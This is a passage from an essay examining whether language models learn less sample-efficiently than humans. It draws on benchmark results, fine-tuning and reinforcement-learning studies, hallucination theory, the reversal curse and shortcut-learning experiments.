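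That result seemed to show that a model could read a grammar book and apply it. Seth Aycock and colleagues tested this by separating the book's explanations from its example sentences, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. A conventional translation program did about as well after fine-tuning on the same examples. This suggests that the models were matching new sentences to translated ones more than following stated rules. They still learned from one book, so this isn't evidence that they are inefficient. The human baseline is weak because it comes from a single person.

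Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released a broader test, CL-bench, in February 2026. Specialists wrote 1,899 tasks that a model can solve only by learning something from the documents supplied with them, such as an invented legal system or an unfamiliar procedure. The ten models they tested solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures sound worse than they are, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement, and there are nearly 17 requirements per task. If a model met each one independently 92% of the time, it would solve about

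$$0.92^{17} \approx 24\%$$

of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also more than a year old, and models of its generation scored next to nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Still, someone who follows 92% of a new procedure may have done the job wrong, and strict scoring is appropriate for work in which every step matters.

### People and small networks on the same task

None of these tests shows whether people and models learn in a similar way. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave essentially the same task to 530 people and to very small transformers. Each trial showed a ring of images and numbers, with an image in the centre that matched one in the ring. The correct answer was the number three steps clockwise from the match. Participants didn't know this rule, but they saw the correct answer after each attempt.

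They could succeed in training either by finding the rule or by memorizing which number went with each image. The researchers then used new images to test whether they had learned the rule. To test memory, the researchers showed a familiar image in the centre but left it out of the ring. Random guessing would score 10% on either test.

| Training images | People: rule | People: memory | Transformers: rule | Transformers: memory |
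|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All equally common | 86% | 7% | about 100% | about 10% |
| A few very common | 17% | 97% | about 10% | about 100% |

Both people and transformers learned the rule when the images varied and memorized when they repeated. When half the trials used varied images and half used repetitive ones, 34% of people and about 62% of the transformers learned both to apply the rule and to memorize. Their methods also looked similar. People who had learned the rule moved the mouse to the matching image and then to the number three steps on. The transformers used an induction head, which finds an earlier match and which participants at Leiter Reports mentioned.

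When people saw varied images first, they found the rule and could still memorize afterwards, but the transformers lost the rule as they began to memorize.

These transformers had only two layers and no language pretraining, so the results may not apply to frontier models. The experiment also doesn't measure sample efficiency, because it compares what each learner ended up doing, not how many trials each needed. It is more useful for showing where fast learning comes from. Both people and transformers could handle a new image immediately, but only after the right sort of training. Other kinds of neural network learned the training trials without acquiring this ability, so the network's design mattered too.

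### Whether vast pretraining spoils the comparison

A critic who raises the data objection can accept all these results and still say that they leave out most of the learning. Astra may have needed only a few dozen actions to learn a game, but it had already been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. If that training counts among Astra's priors in Chollet's ratio, its quick learning of the games counts for much less.

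The reply is that the human testers also had decades of experience, and that ARC Prize designed the games to require only ideas that small children have. If the design worked, most of Astra's training data gave it no direct advantage.

That reply is strong as long as developers have not trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize intends its official scores for systems that nobody has specially prepared, but companies keep their training data secret, and the public games had been available for months by September. Purpose-built systems can do well without being generally intelligent. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with only 76 million parameters and no earlier pretraining reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The scores of Astra and its successors are therefore evidence of general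 learning only to the extent that the games were new to them. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes thorough preparation harder but not impossible.

These results still matter even though pretraining came first. Frontier models have now taken something like the shogi test for Chen and colleagues' two chess masters, and have done better than most people. If the slow master learned shogi in half as many moves as the fast one, we would stop calling him a slow learner, however long he had spent on chess, though we might still call his education very wasteful.

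The game results are weaker evidence against the objection when it concerns longer and messier kinds of learning. The median attempt by a human tester lasted 7.4 minutes, while learning a new job can take months. Over that time, a model with fixed parameters has to rely on summaries and notes, and Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had only notes.

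## How much data it takes to train a new skill into a model

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, but a model doesn't carry what it learns in one session into the next unless someone saves its notes. To make a skill last, developers normally have to change the model's parameters. Patel is referring to this kind of learning when he says that a trained model still needs something like a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

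### The same lesson for people and models

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland compared how people and language models learned a ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess. The ranking was invented, so neither could already know it. Learners answered true-or-false questions about neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein, and saw the correct answer each time. During training, each pair of names appeared in the same order. The final test added questions with the names reversed and questions about people further apart in the ranking.

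Seventy-two people took the lesson, and the researchers fine-tuned three models with about 70 billion parameters each on the same questions. People took ten rounds on average to pass 90% on the practice questions, and the models took 35. By the end, the models answered every practice question correctly, but they did no better than chance when the names were in the opposite order. For example, a model could learn that Lincoln is better than Einstein without being able to tell whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln.

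Eight of the 40 test questions came from the practice set. Someone who had memorized those and guessed the rest would score

$$\frac{8 + 32 \times 0.5}{40} = 60\%$$

on average. The fine-tuned models scored 73% when the ranking put Presley above Einstein and 79% when it put Einstein first, as most people would expect. People scored 86% and 90%. So the models had learned more than eight separate answers, but they got much less out of the lesson than people did.

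The comparison favours people a little, because Han and McClelland left out the 18 participants who hadn't learned the practice questions well enough. Other training settings might also have changed the models' speed. Even so, the models' need for 3.5 times as many rounds is a small disadvantage next to the data gap. Their inability to reverse a fact is more serious, since it isn't clear that more practice with the same questions would fix it.

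The same models did better when the researchers put the practice questions and answers in the input instead of fine-tuning on them. They scored above 90% within two rounds, but they had an advantage over people, who could not look up earlier answers. They also drew more correct inferences than when fine-tuned, though still fewer than people.

More than half of the successful participants said they had put the five names in order in their heads while practising, although nobody had told them to. Participants who did this scored about ten percentage points higher than the others. One of the models had not made such a ranking itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland gave it the finished one.

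Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a broader comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. (McClelland was also on this team.) In one test, the training text described invented celebrities, for example by giving a director's name and then the title of her film. The model then had to pick the director from four names, given only the film. It was nearly always right when the training text was in its input, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on the same text. Guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come at the end of a description in training, so its score reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn.

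Fine-tuning worked better when the facts supported each other. In an invented classification of animals and objects, fine-tuned models scored above chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other statements in the text supported the same conclusions. In-context learning still did better overall, but neither method did well on a category for which the text gave only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model write out what followed from the training text, including the reversed statements, and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Scores rose to about the level of in-context learning and sometimes above it, although the extra text contained no new facts about the world. The best human participants did something similar unprompted. The improvement suggests that fine-tuning gets little from a small lesson partly because the model hasn't first worked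 out what the lesson implies. The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores may not hold for current ones.

### What a model learns from one attempt

To train skills such as programming, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

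If all 16 attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose it succeeds once in 100 attempts. The chance that a whole group fails is

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85,$$

so 85% of the groups are wasted. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model has to write a million tokens on average for each success.

The successes don't tell it much either. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A right-or-wrong mark answers one such question, so it carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. It carries less if the result was easy to predict. For a success rate of $p$, the average is

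$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the model's chance of success is $p = 0.01$, the mark on each attempt provides about 0.08 bits of information, so 100 attempts provide about 8 bits, compared with 100 bits at $p = 0.5$. Because the same mark applies to every step, training also makes a pointless detour in a successful attempt more likely, until further attempts correct this.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that for most of pretraining, a model can gain about 3 bits from each token. Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text would give it 30,000 bits, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length would give it one bit at most. The difference is larger for tasks that take more tokens, and some take a million.

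The marks contain little information in total. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 10,400 steps of 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The marks for those 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, a model could get as much information from about thirteen 100,000-word books.

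Yet reinforcement learning works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a good explanation, which is that the few bits the model gets are all about the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with finishing a given task, while a mark depends only on whether the model finished it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, add that repeated attempts separate what matters from what doesn't. Habits that help the model succeed keep turning up in good attempts, while the effects of irrelevant choices tend to cancel out. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a solved problem has to imitate the solver's wording along with the reasoning.

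The 2026 essay also points out that a model can improve substantially in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning, and calls this sample efficient. But each step can involve many attempts. If it involves 1,000, the model has practised 10,000 times after ten steps, which few people would call quick learning. The essay is more convincing when it argues that a few bits of well-targeted feedback can improve a model that is already close to having a skill, but can't teach it a language from scratch.

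### Tasks written by experts

This helps explain why AI companies pay so much for expert help. If training on expert solutions raises a model's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, each later attempt carries twelve times as much information.

Patel says training a model in each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He cites job advertisements from the data companies Mercor and Surge, which show how specialized the work is but not how many experts a skill requires.

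The market for training data is large. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Handshake, a competitor, has reached nearly $1 billion a year in revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

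These two companies alone support Patel's statement that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. If Mercor's contractors earned an average of $100 an hour (an invented figure), they did about four million hours of work in six months. But that work covered many skills and several customers, and some of it was for testing models rather than training them. Companies may also find it profitable to buy far more data than a model needs to become competent.

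Patel's other figure is that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Published experiments vary a lot. Thinking Machines used 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At the other end, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on 1,209 problems with 1,024 attempts per step, and its score on one test peaked after 1,160 steps:

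$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}160}{1{,}209} \approx 980 \text{ attempts per problem}.$$

So Patel's figure is realistic for some training runs but too high for others.

### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, and its score on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems gave the same result. Another single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked equally well.

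The model had practised the sail problem about 1.9 million times by the time it reached its best score, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that models need a lot of data to improve. The model also had little to learn from the problem. Before training, it usually got everything right up to the last step, a cube root, and it got that right more than half the time too. The official answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

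Wang and colleagues then replaced the official answer with 929725, which the model never gave, so no attempt could be marked correct. The test score still rose to 64.4%. A separate part of the training, which encourages varied output, raised the score almost as much by itself. Such training can't have taught the model mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in some runs to better formatting, since the untrained model often failed to present a final answer properly. A Llama model, which belongs to a different family, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem.

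Other researchers have got good results from little data. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially designed problem improved a model's reasoning in several sciences, and did so more than training on larger datasets. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ye and others in which fine-tuning on about a thousand examples was enough to produce strong mathematical reasoning.

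The usual reply is that such training draws out abilities the model already had. Morris and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained a model with 7.6 billion parameters using reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes in total. The model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training every parameter. Twenty-six bytes is too little to store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed a different style, such as writing longer solutions.

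Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the idea by combining a small model with a copy of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. The original wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, the researchers used the trained copy's choice. They did this at only 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the improvement on difficult competition problems. Just making the original begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. So the original could already write most of a good solution, but it needed help at the points where a solution could continue in different ways.

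If a trained model only finds solutions that the original could already produce, the original should solve the same problems when given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the originals do catch up, and eventually solve more problems than the trained models. But enough attempts will also produce lucky guesses. In the American competition that Zhang and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at each problem would solve about 23% of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its original abilities.

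The distinction can also matter less than it sounds. A model that finds a proof once in a billion attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody could use it. Training that raises the rate to one in two in practice gives the model a new skill.

The reply is still right that the one-problem experiments don't show that a model can acquire something really new from almost no data. But it also weakens Patel's comparison, because an adult who picks up a new programming language in a week already understands loops, functions and debugging. To show that a model learns less efficiently than a person, we need to compare them on a skill that is about equally new to both. Han and McClelland's chess ranking meets that condition, but it is a very small lesson, and the models' disadvantage there was far smaller than a hundred professors to one.

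### Learning after release

Continual learning would let a model keep training after release without losing old skills, much as an employee keeps learning on the job. This is difficult because the parameters that change when a model learns something new also support everything else the model can do. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, mixed question-and-answer examples into some of their training text so that the model wouldn't get worse at answering questions.

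Developers can protect old skills by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. Thinking Machines found that even the smallest standard version of this method, with 3 million extra parameters for a model of 8 billion, matched full training in its reinforcement learning experiments. A single server can keep many of these sets in memory and use them with the same model. Developers can remove a set to get the original model back.

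Morris and colleagues took this much further in 2026 with their 13 parameters. They found that larger models needed fewer extra parameters, and they expect that models with trillions of parameters could learn many tasks with just a handful of extra ones. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, so a company could store a separate set for each of a million customers in 26 megabytes. Morris and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Shenfeld and others, which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning.

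Storage, then, is probably not the main obstacle. Separate sets of parameters prevent interference by keeping lessons apart, but an employee has to combine lessons learned at different times. The tiny updates also worked only with reinforcement learning, and Morris and colleagues tested them only on mathematics, where a program can mark as many attempts as the model makes. An employee whose manager corrects a report gets only one example and has no program to mark further attempts.

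Lampinen and colleagues' method seems better suited to such a correction, because the model could work out what the correction implies before training on it. An assistant that learned a client's preference could write out how it affects contracts, invoices and emails. But Lampinen and colleagues trained the model on one fixed collection of facts at a time. They didn't test whether it could repeat this process for months, with some lessons replacing earlier ones, as learning a job would require.

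### One lesson for every copy

As Patel points out, a developer can afford wasteful training if enough people use the result. Suppose that it costs $500 in working time to teach an accountant a new tax rule. Teaching 100,000 accountants costs $50 million. If a developer spends $5 million on experts and computing to train the rule into a model, every copy of the model has it, at a tenth of the cost. (These numbers are invented.)

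The calculation is very different for a rule that only one firm uses. Teaching the firm's 20 accountants would cost $10,000, so it would not be worth spending $5 million to train the rule into a model. The economic reply is therefore weak for the local knowledge that makes someone useful in a particular office. Unless training becomes much cheaper, a model has to get that knowledge from its input and notes.

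Foody thinks many companies can already afford to start from an open model and train it for their own work, using a fraction of a frontier developer's resources. He sells this service, so he has an interest in saying so. Mercor does seem to be planning for this, since it expects that by 2030 less than a third of its revenue will come from companies that build foundation models.

Patel describes a more ambitious plan at the leading AI companies, which hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find out how to make models learn efficiently. A company could justify an enormous amount of training on AI research, because success would reduce the training needed for every later skill. Patel leaves open whether models that learn so inefficiently can solve the research problems that stand in the way.

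## How dependence on training data produces failures

Language models' failures support the objection about data only if inefficient learning causes those failures. But a model could also fail because of what its training rewards or how it represents text, and a more efficient learner with the same training would then make the same mistakes.

To tell these explanations apart, it helps to imagine an ideal reader that learns everything its training text supports in one reading. If this reader would still make a particular mistake, inefficient learning isn't the cause.

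### Rare and missing facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Confident falsehoods like these, which researchers call hallucinations, can do real harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, mentions lawyers who were fined \$5,000 for submitting invented court cases.

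A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can know it only if it appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays will be missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. When so many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of any further statements collected from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays hadn't appeared before.

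A pretrained model has no information about those people's birthdays. But it has learned to continue text in the way its training text does, and that text usually gives a date. The model therefore spreads its probability over all 365 dates and produces one of them, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The result is an error rate of nearly 20%. More exactly, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

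$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements and $s$ is the share of them that concern a birthday mentioned only once. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, because a simple adjustment to the probabilities of a badly calibrated model would reduce its loss. With $\delta = 0$, the minimum in the example is

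$$0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18.$$

The theorem covers every possible learning method, including one that memorizes each statement perfectly the first time, so it doesn't prove that models can't learn from a single example. The number of facts that appear only once matters in the formula because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. Even a learner with perfect memory would therefore invent birthdays if it had learned only to produce text like its training text. People don't know strangers' birthdays either, but they usually admit it.

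The 18% error rate is a minimum, and inefficient learning can push the actual rate higher. A model that has to read a date several times before it can recall it will also get many of the birthdays that appear only once in its training data wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get frequently repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

The theorem also works best for facts that follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the 2023 version assumes unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for surnames, because a child often shares a parent's surname.

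Developers can train a pretrained model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable after such training. They think hallucinations persist largely because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while an honest answer earns nothing. They suggest telling the model in advance that a mistake costs, for example, nine points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then earns an average of

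$$p - 9(1 - p) = 10p - 9,$$

so guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% confident.

Kalai and colleagues took their examples from models available in May 2025, so the examples don't show how often current frontier models invent dates. But their explanation applies to pretrained models in general. They attribute most of the problem to the training objective and the tests, and relatively little to inefficient learning.

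### Facts learned in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, each worded 30 ways with the description before the name (for example, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne). The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

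When the training data stated a fact with the name before the description, a model given the description rated the correct name as no more probable than a random one. Larger models had the same problem, and increasing the training set from 3,000 examples to 40,000 didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. This result is harder to interpret than the first, because GPT-4 may have avoided answering some questions about people who aren't famous.

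The likely cause is that a model in pretraining only predicts what comes next. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches it to predict Pfeiffer from Cruise, but not Cruise from Pfeiffer. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training in one direction strengthens the parameters that link the first item to the second but leaves those for the opposite link at zero.

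The failure disappears when the statement is in GPT-4's input, because the model can find Pfeiffer's name in the text and use the words around it instead of recalling the fact. But models have to acquire this skill. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes models about the size of GPT-2 that make reversal errors even when the statement is in their input.

Changing the training objective changes how well models do on reversal tasks, which supports the view that the objective causes the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned to predict the next token, with GLM, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar advantage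 in models that learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text.

These objectives may improve a model's answers more than they fix the underlying problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that the objectives help only if training makes the model predict the item it will later have to recall. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. A model may therefore answer both questions about Cruise and Pfeiffer without having one piece of knowledge that covers both.

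An ideal reader would need to see such a fact in only one order, so the models do learn inefficiently here. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that even trillions of tokens don't solve the problem because a small number of facts account for a large share of all mentions, while a huge number come up very rarely and many of those may appear in only one order. They got much better results on reversal tasks by also training models on the text backwards, with names and similar phrases left intact, though this method uses every word twice.

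The 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Han and McClelland, and by Lampinen and colleagues, produced the same failure, though with models from 2024 or earlier.

### The pull of likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that next-word prediction would bias models towards common text, even in tasks where only a fixed rule matters. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the original message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

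GPT-4 also did better at common versions of a task. On the internet, shift ciphers that move each letter 13 places are over 100 times as common as those that move each letter 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

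GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 12 is what we would expect from an inefficient learner. The ideal reader would have worked out the general rule from the many examples with a shift of 13 and applied it to any other shift.

The preference for probable sentences is different, because even a very efficient learner would expect some sentences more than others. Suppose that a model's rough attempt at decoding fits the correct but unusual sentence 100 times better than it fits a common sentence, while the common sentence is 1,000 times more probable as a piece of text. (The numbers are invented.) The odds in favour of the correct sentence are then

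$$100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10},$$

and the model will probably choose the wrong one. If it had worked through the message letter by letter, the correct sentence might have fitted a million times better, and the odds would have been 1,000 to 1 in its favour. People also fall back on what they expect when they read bad handwriting. The expectation does little harm if the reading is careful enough.

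This would explain why models improved when they began to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It usually scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Its scores differed more on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

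Models have since solved much harder ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how people used AI to crack dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. GPT-6 Astra took six hours to solve a coded message from 1809 that Napoleon had ordered, without having the key. GPT-4 had failed on most of the improbable messages even when given the exact rule.

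However, these successes don't test the effect that McCoy and colleagues found, because the messages contained ordinary language. Code-breakers rely on this, since they judge a key mainly by whether it turns gibberish into sensible sentences. A bias towards likely text can even help, although a decoded message can sound plausible and still be wrong. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes such successes to AI's skill at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. His example was a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 had reportedly solved in 44 minutes, but a reader soon linked to a refutation.

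A proper retest would give a current model a coded message that decodes to nonsense, along with the key. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses a related design with two families of small models, showing each model random letters and asking which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Because the letters contain no evidence for any shift, a consistent preference must come from the model.

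The effect may no longer matter much in practice for shift ciphers, because a model that can run code can decode any message with a few lines. It could matter more when someone asks a model to read an old letter with unusual phrasing, since no short program can check the model's reading.

### Irrelevant details and other shortcuts

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example of a shortcut. Researchers trained a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions, and it became highly accurate. But it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training images of malignant lesions.

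The Apple study that added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems may have found a similar shortcut. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave models the problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is

$$44 + 58 + 88 = 190,$$

but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The small model Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly.

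In ordinary school problems, nearly every number matters, and a remark about some of the items often means that the solver should subtract them. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore think that the models copied familiar patterns of calculation instead of reasoning about the situation. They put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant detail, in the input. This made little difference to some models, though a few of the weaker ones improved a lot.

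A million more problems in which every number matters would still support the shortcut of using every number, because even an ideal reader couldn't tell from such problems alone whether to use all the numbers or only the relevant ones. It would need to know from elsewhere that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The models presumably had that information, since they were trained on so much other text, but they failed to use it. The narrow range of training problems made the shortcut possible, but it doesn't fully explain why the models used it.

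Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for where errors arise inside Llama-3.3-70B, a model that processes text in 80 successive layers. When the model solves a problem correctly, its intermediate results change in a regular order. By layer 22, a simple classifier can no longer detect the names and objects in the story. The model selects the operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers around layer 40, and has the answer by layer 80. Adding an irrelevant clause to the problem disrupts the choice of operations.

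Qu and Gomes traced the failures to a small group of attention heads, which are components of the model's attention mechanism. Some pushed Llama towards the wrong calculation and others pushed against it. When they strengthened the heads that pushed against the wrong calculation, Llama solved 51% of the problems it had failed because of irrelevant clauses. The failure therefore looks less like a complete absence of reasoning, since Llama had a workable procedure for solving the problems but a distracting sentence could disrupt one step.

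Newer models handle changes to familiar problems better, but not perfectly. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and o3, on school mathematics problems they had rewritten around a new story while keeping the answer the same. In one version, a shopper ends up with 1% of her \$1,100 as change instead of \$11. They also rewrote problems from two earlier collections that already contained changes.

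| Type of change | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| Simple paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | 8.3 |
| Mixed changes, including irrelevant details | 5.4 |
| Mixed changes, then a new story | 13.5 |

GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost only 3.8 points on the mixed changes, but 9.1 when the problems also had a new story. Both losses are much smaller than those Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2024, though the two tests differ. Singh and colleagues favoured problems on which three older models disagreed, so their results exaggerate how often rewording causes errors in everyday use.

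Part of each drop in score may occur because models do unusually well on the original problems, which date from 2021 and have circulated widely. The rewriting accidentally changed the calculation that some problems required, yet models sometimes still gave the original answer, presumably from memory. When Singh and colleagues rewrote questions from a collection released in November 2025, the models' scores did not drop. This fits Mitchell's warning about testing models on material they may have seen.

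Small models still have trouble with irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026), which uses problems in Bengali, found that adding such details lowered the scores of models trained to reason by 14 to 20 points and those of ordinary models by up to 41. The extra reasoning reduced the losses but used about five times as many tokens. Bengali is harder for these models than English because they were trained on much less of it, so the losses might be smaller in English.

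A model could also use grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines false associations between sentence structure and subject matter. If nearly all the questions of the form "Where is X located?" in a model's training text are about geography, the model could learn to respond to that form with the name of a country, and might do so even if X were a made-up word. A few well-chosen exceptions in the training text could weaken this association, which more text of the same kind would only strengthen.

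### Accurate predictions without the right law

A network can also predict something very well without learning what causes it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of this with planetary orbits. Researchers trained a network to predict where planets would go next, which it learned to do accurately. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as

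$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers fine-tuned the network on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need only a few examples to get the rest right. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers, and it found what the paper calls a "nonsensical force law".

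The network could do its original task without the law, though. A planet's orbit around a star is close to an ellipse, and someone who has seen enough ellipses can continue one without knowing about gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits decades before Newton explained them. If training rewards only accurate predictions, it doesn't favor the law over a simpler method that predicts the training cases equally well.

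More orbits of the same kind would therefore not have helped much. The training data would probably have had to include cases where the simpler method fails, such as two large planets that pull each other off course. Newton also had other kinds of evidence, including how objects fall on Earth, which suggested that the same law covered falling objects and orbits.

This network was trained on orbits, not text, so its failure doesn't show that a frontier language model lacks a good internal model of the world. Frontier models can build an explicit account of how something works when a task requires it, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the orbit study does show that accurate predictions are weak evidence of such an account. To find out whether a system has one, we have to test it on a task that would be easy with the right account but not with a shortcut.

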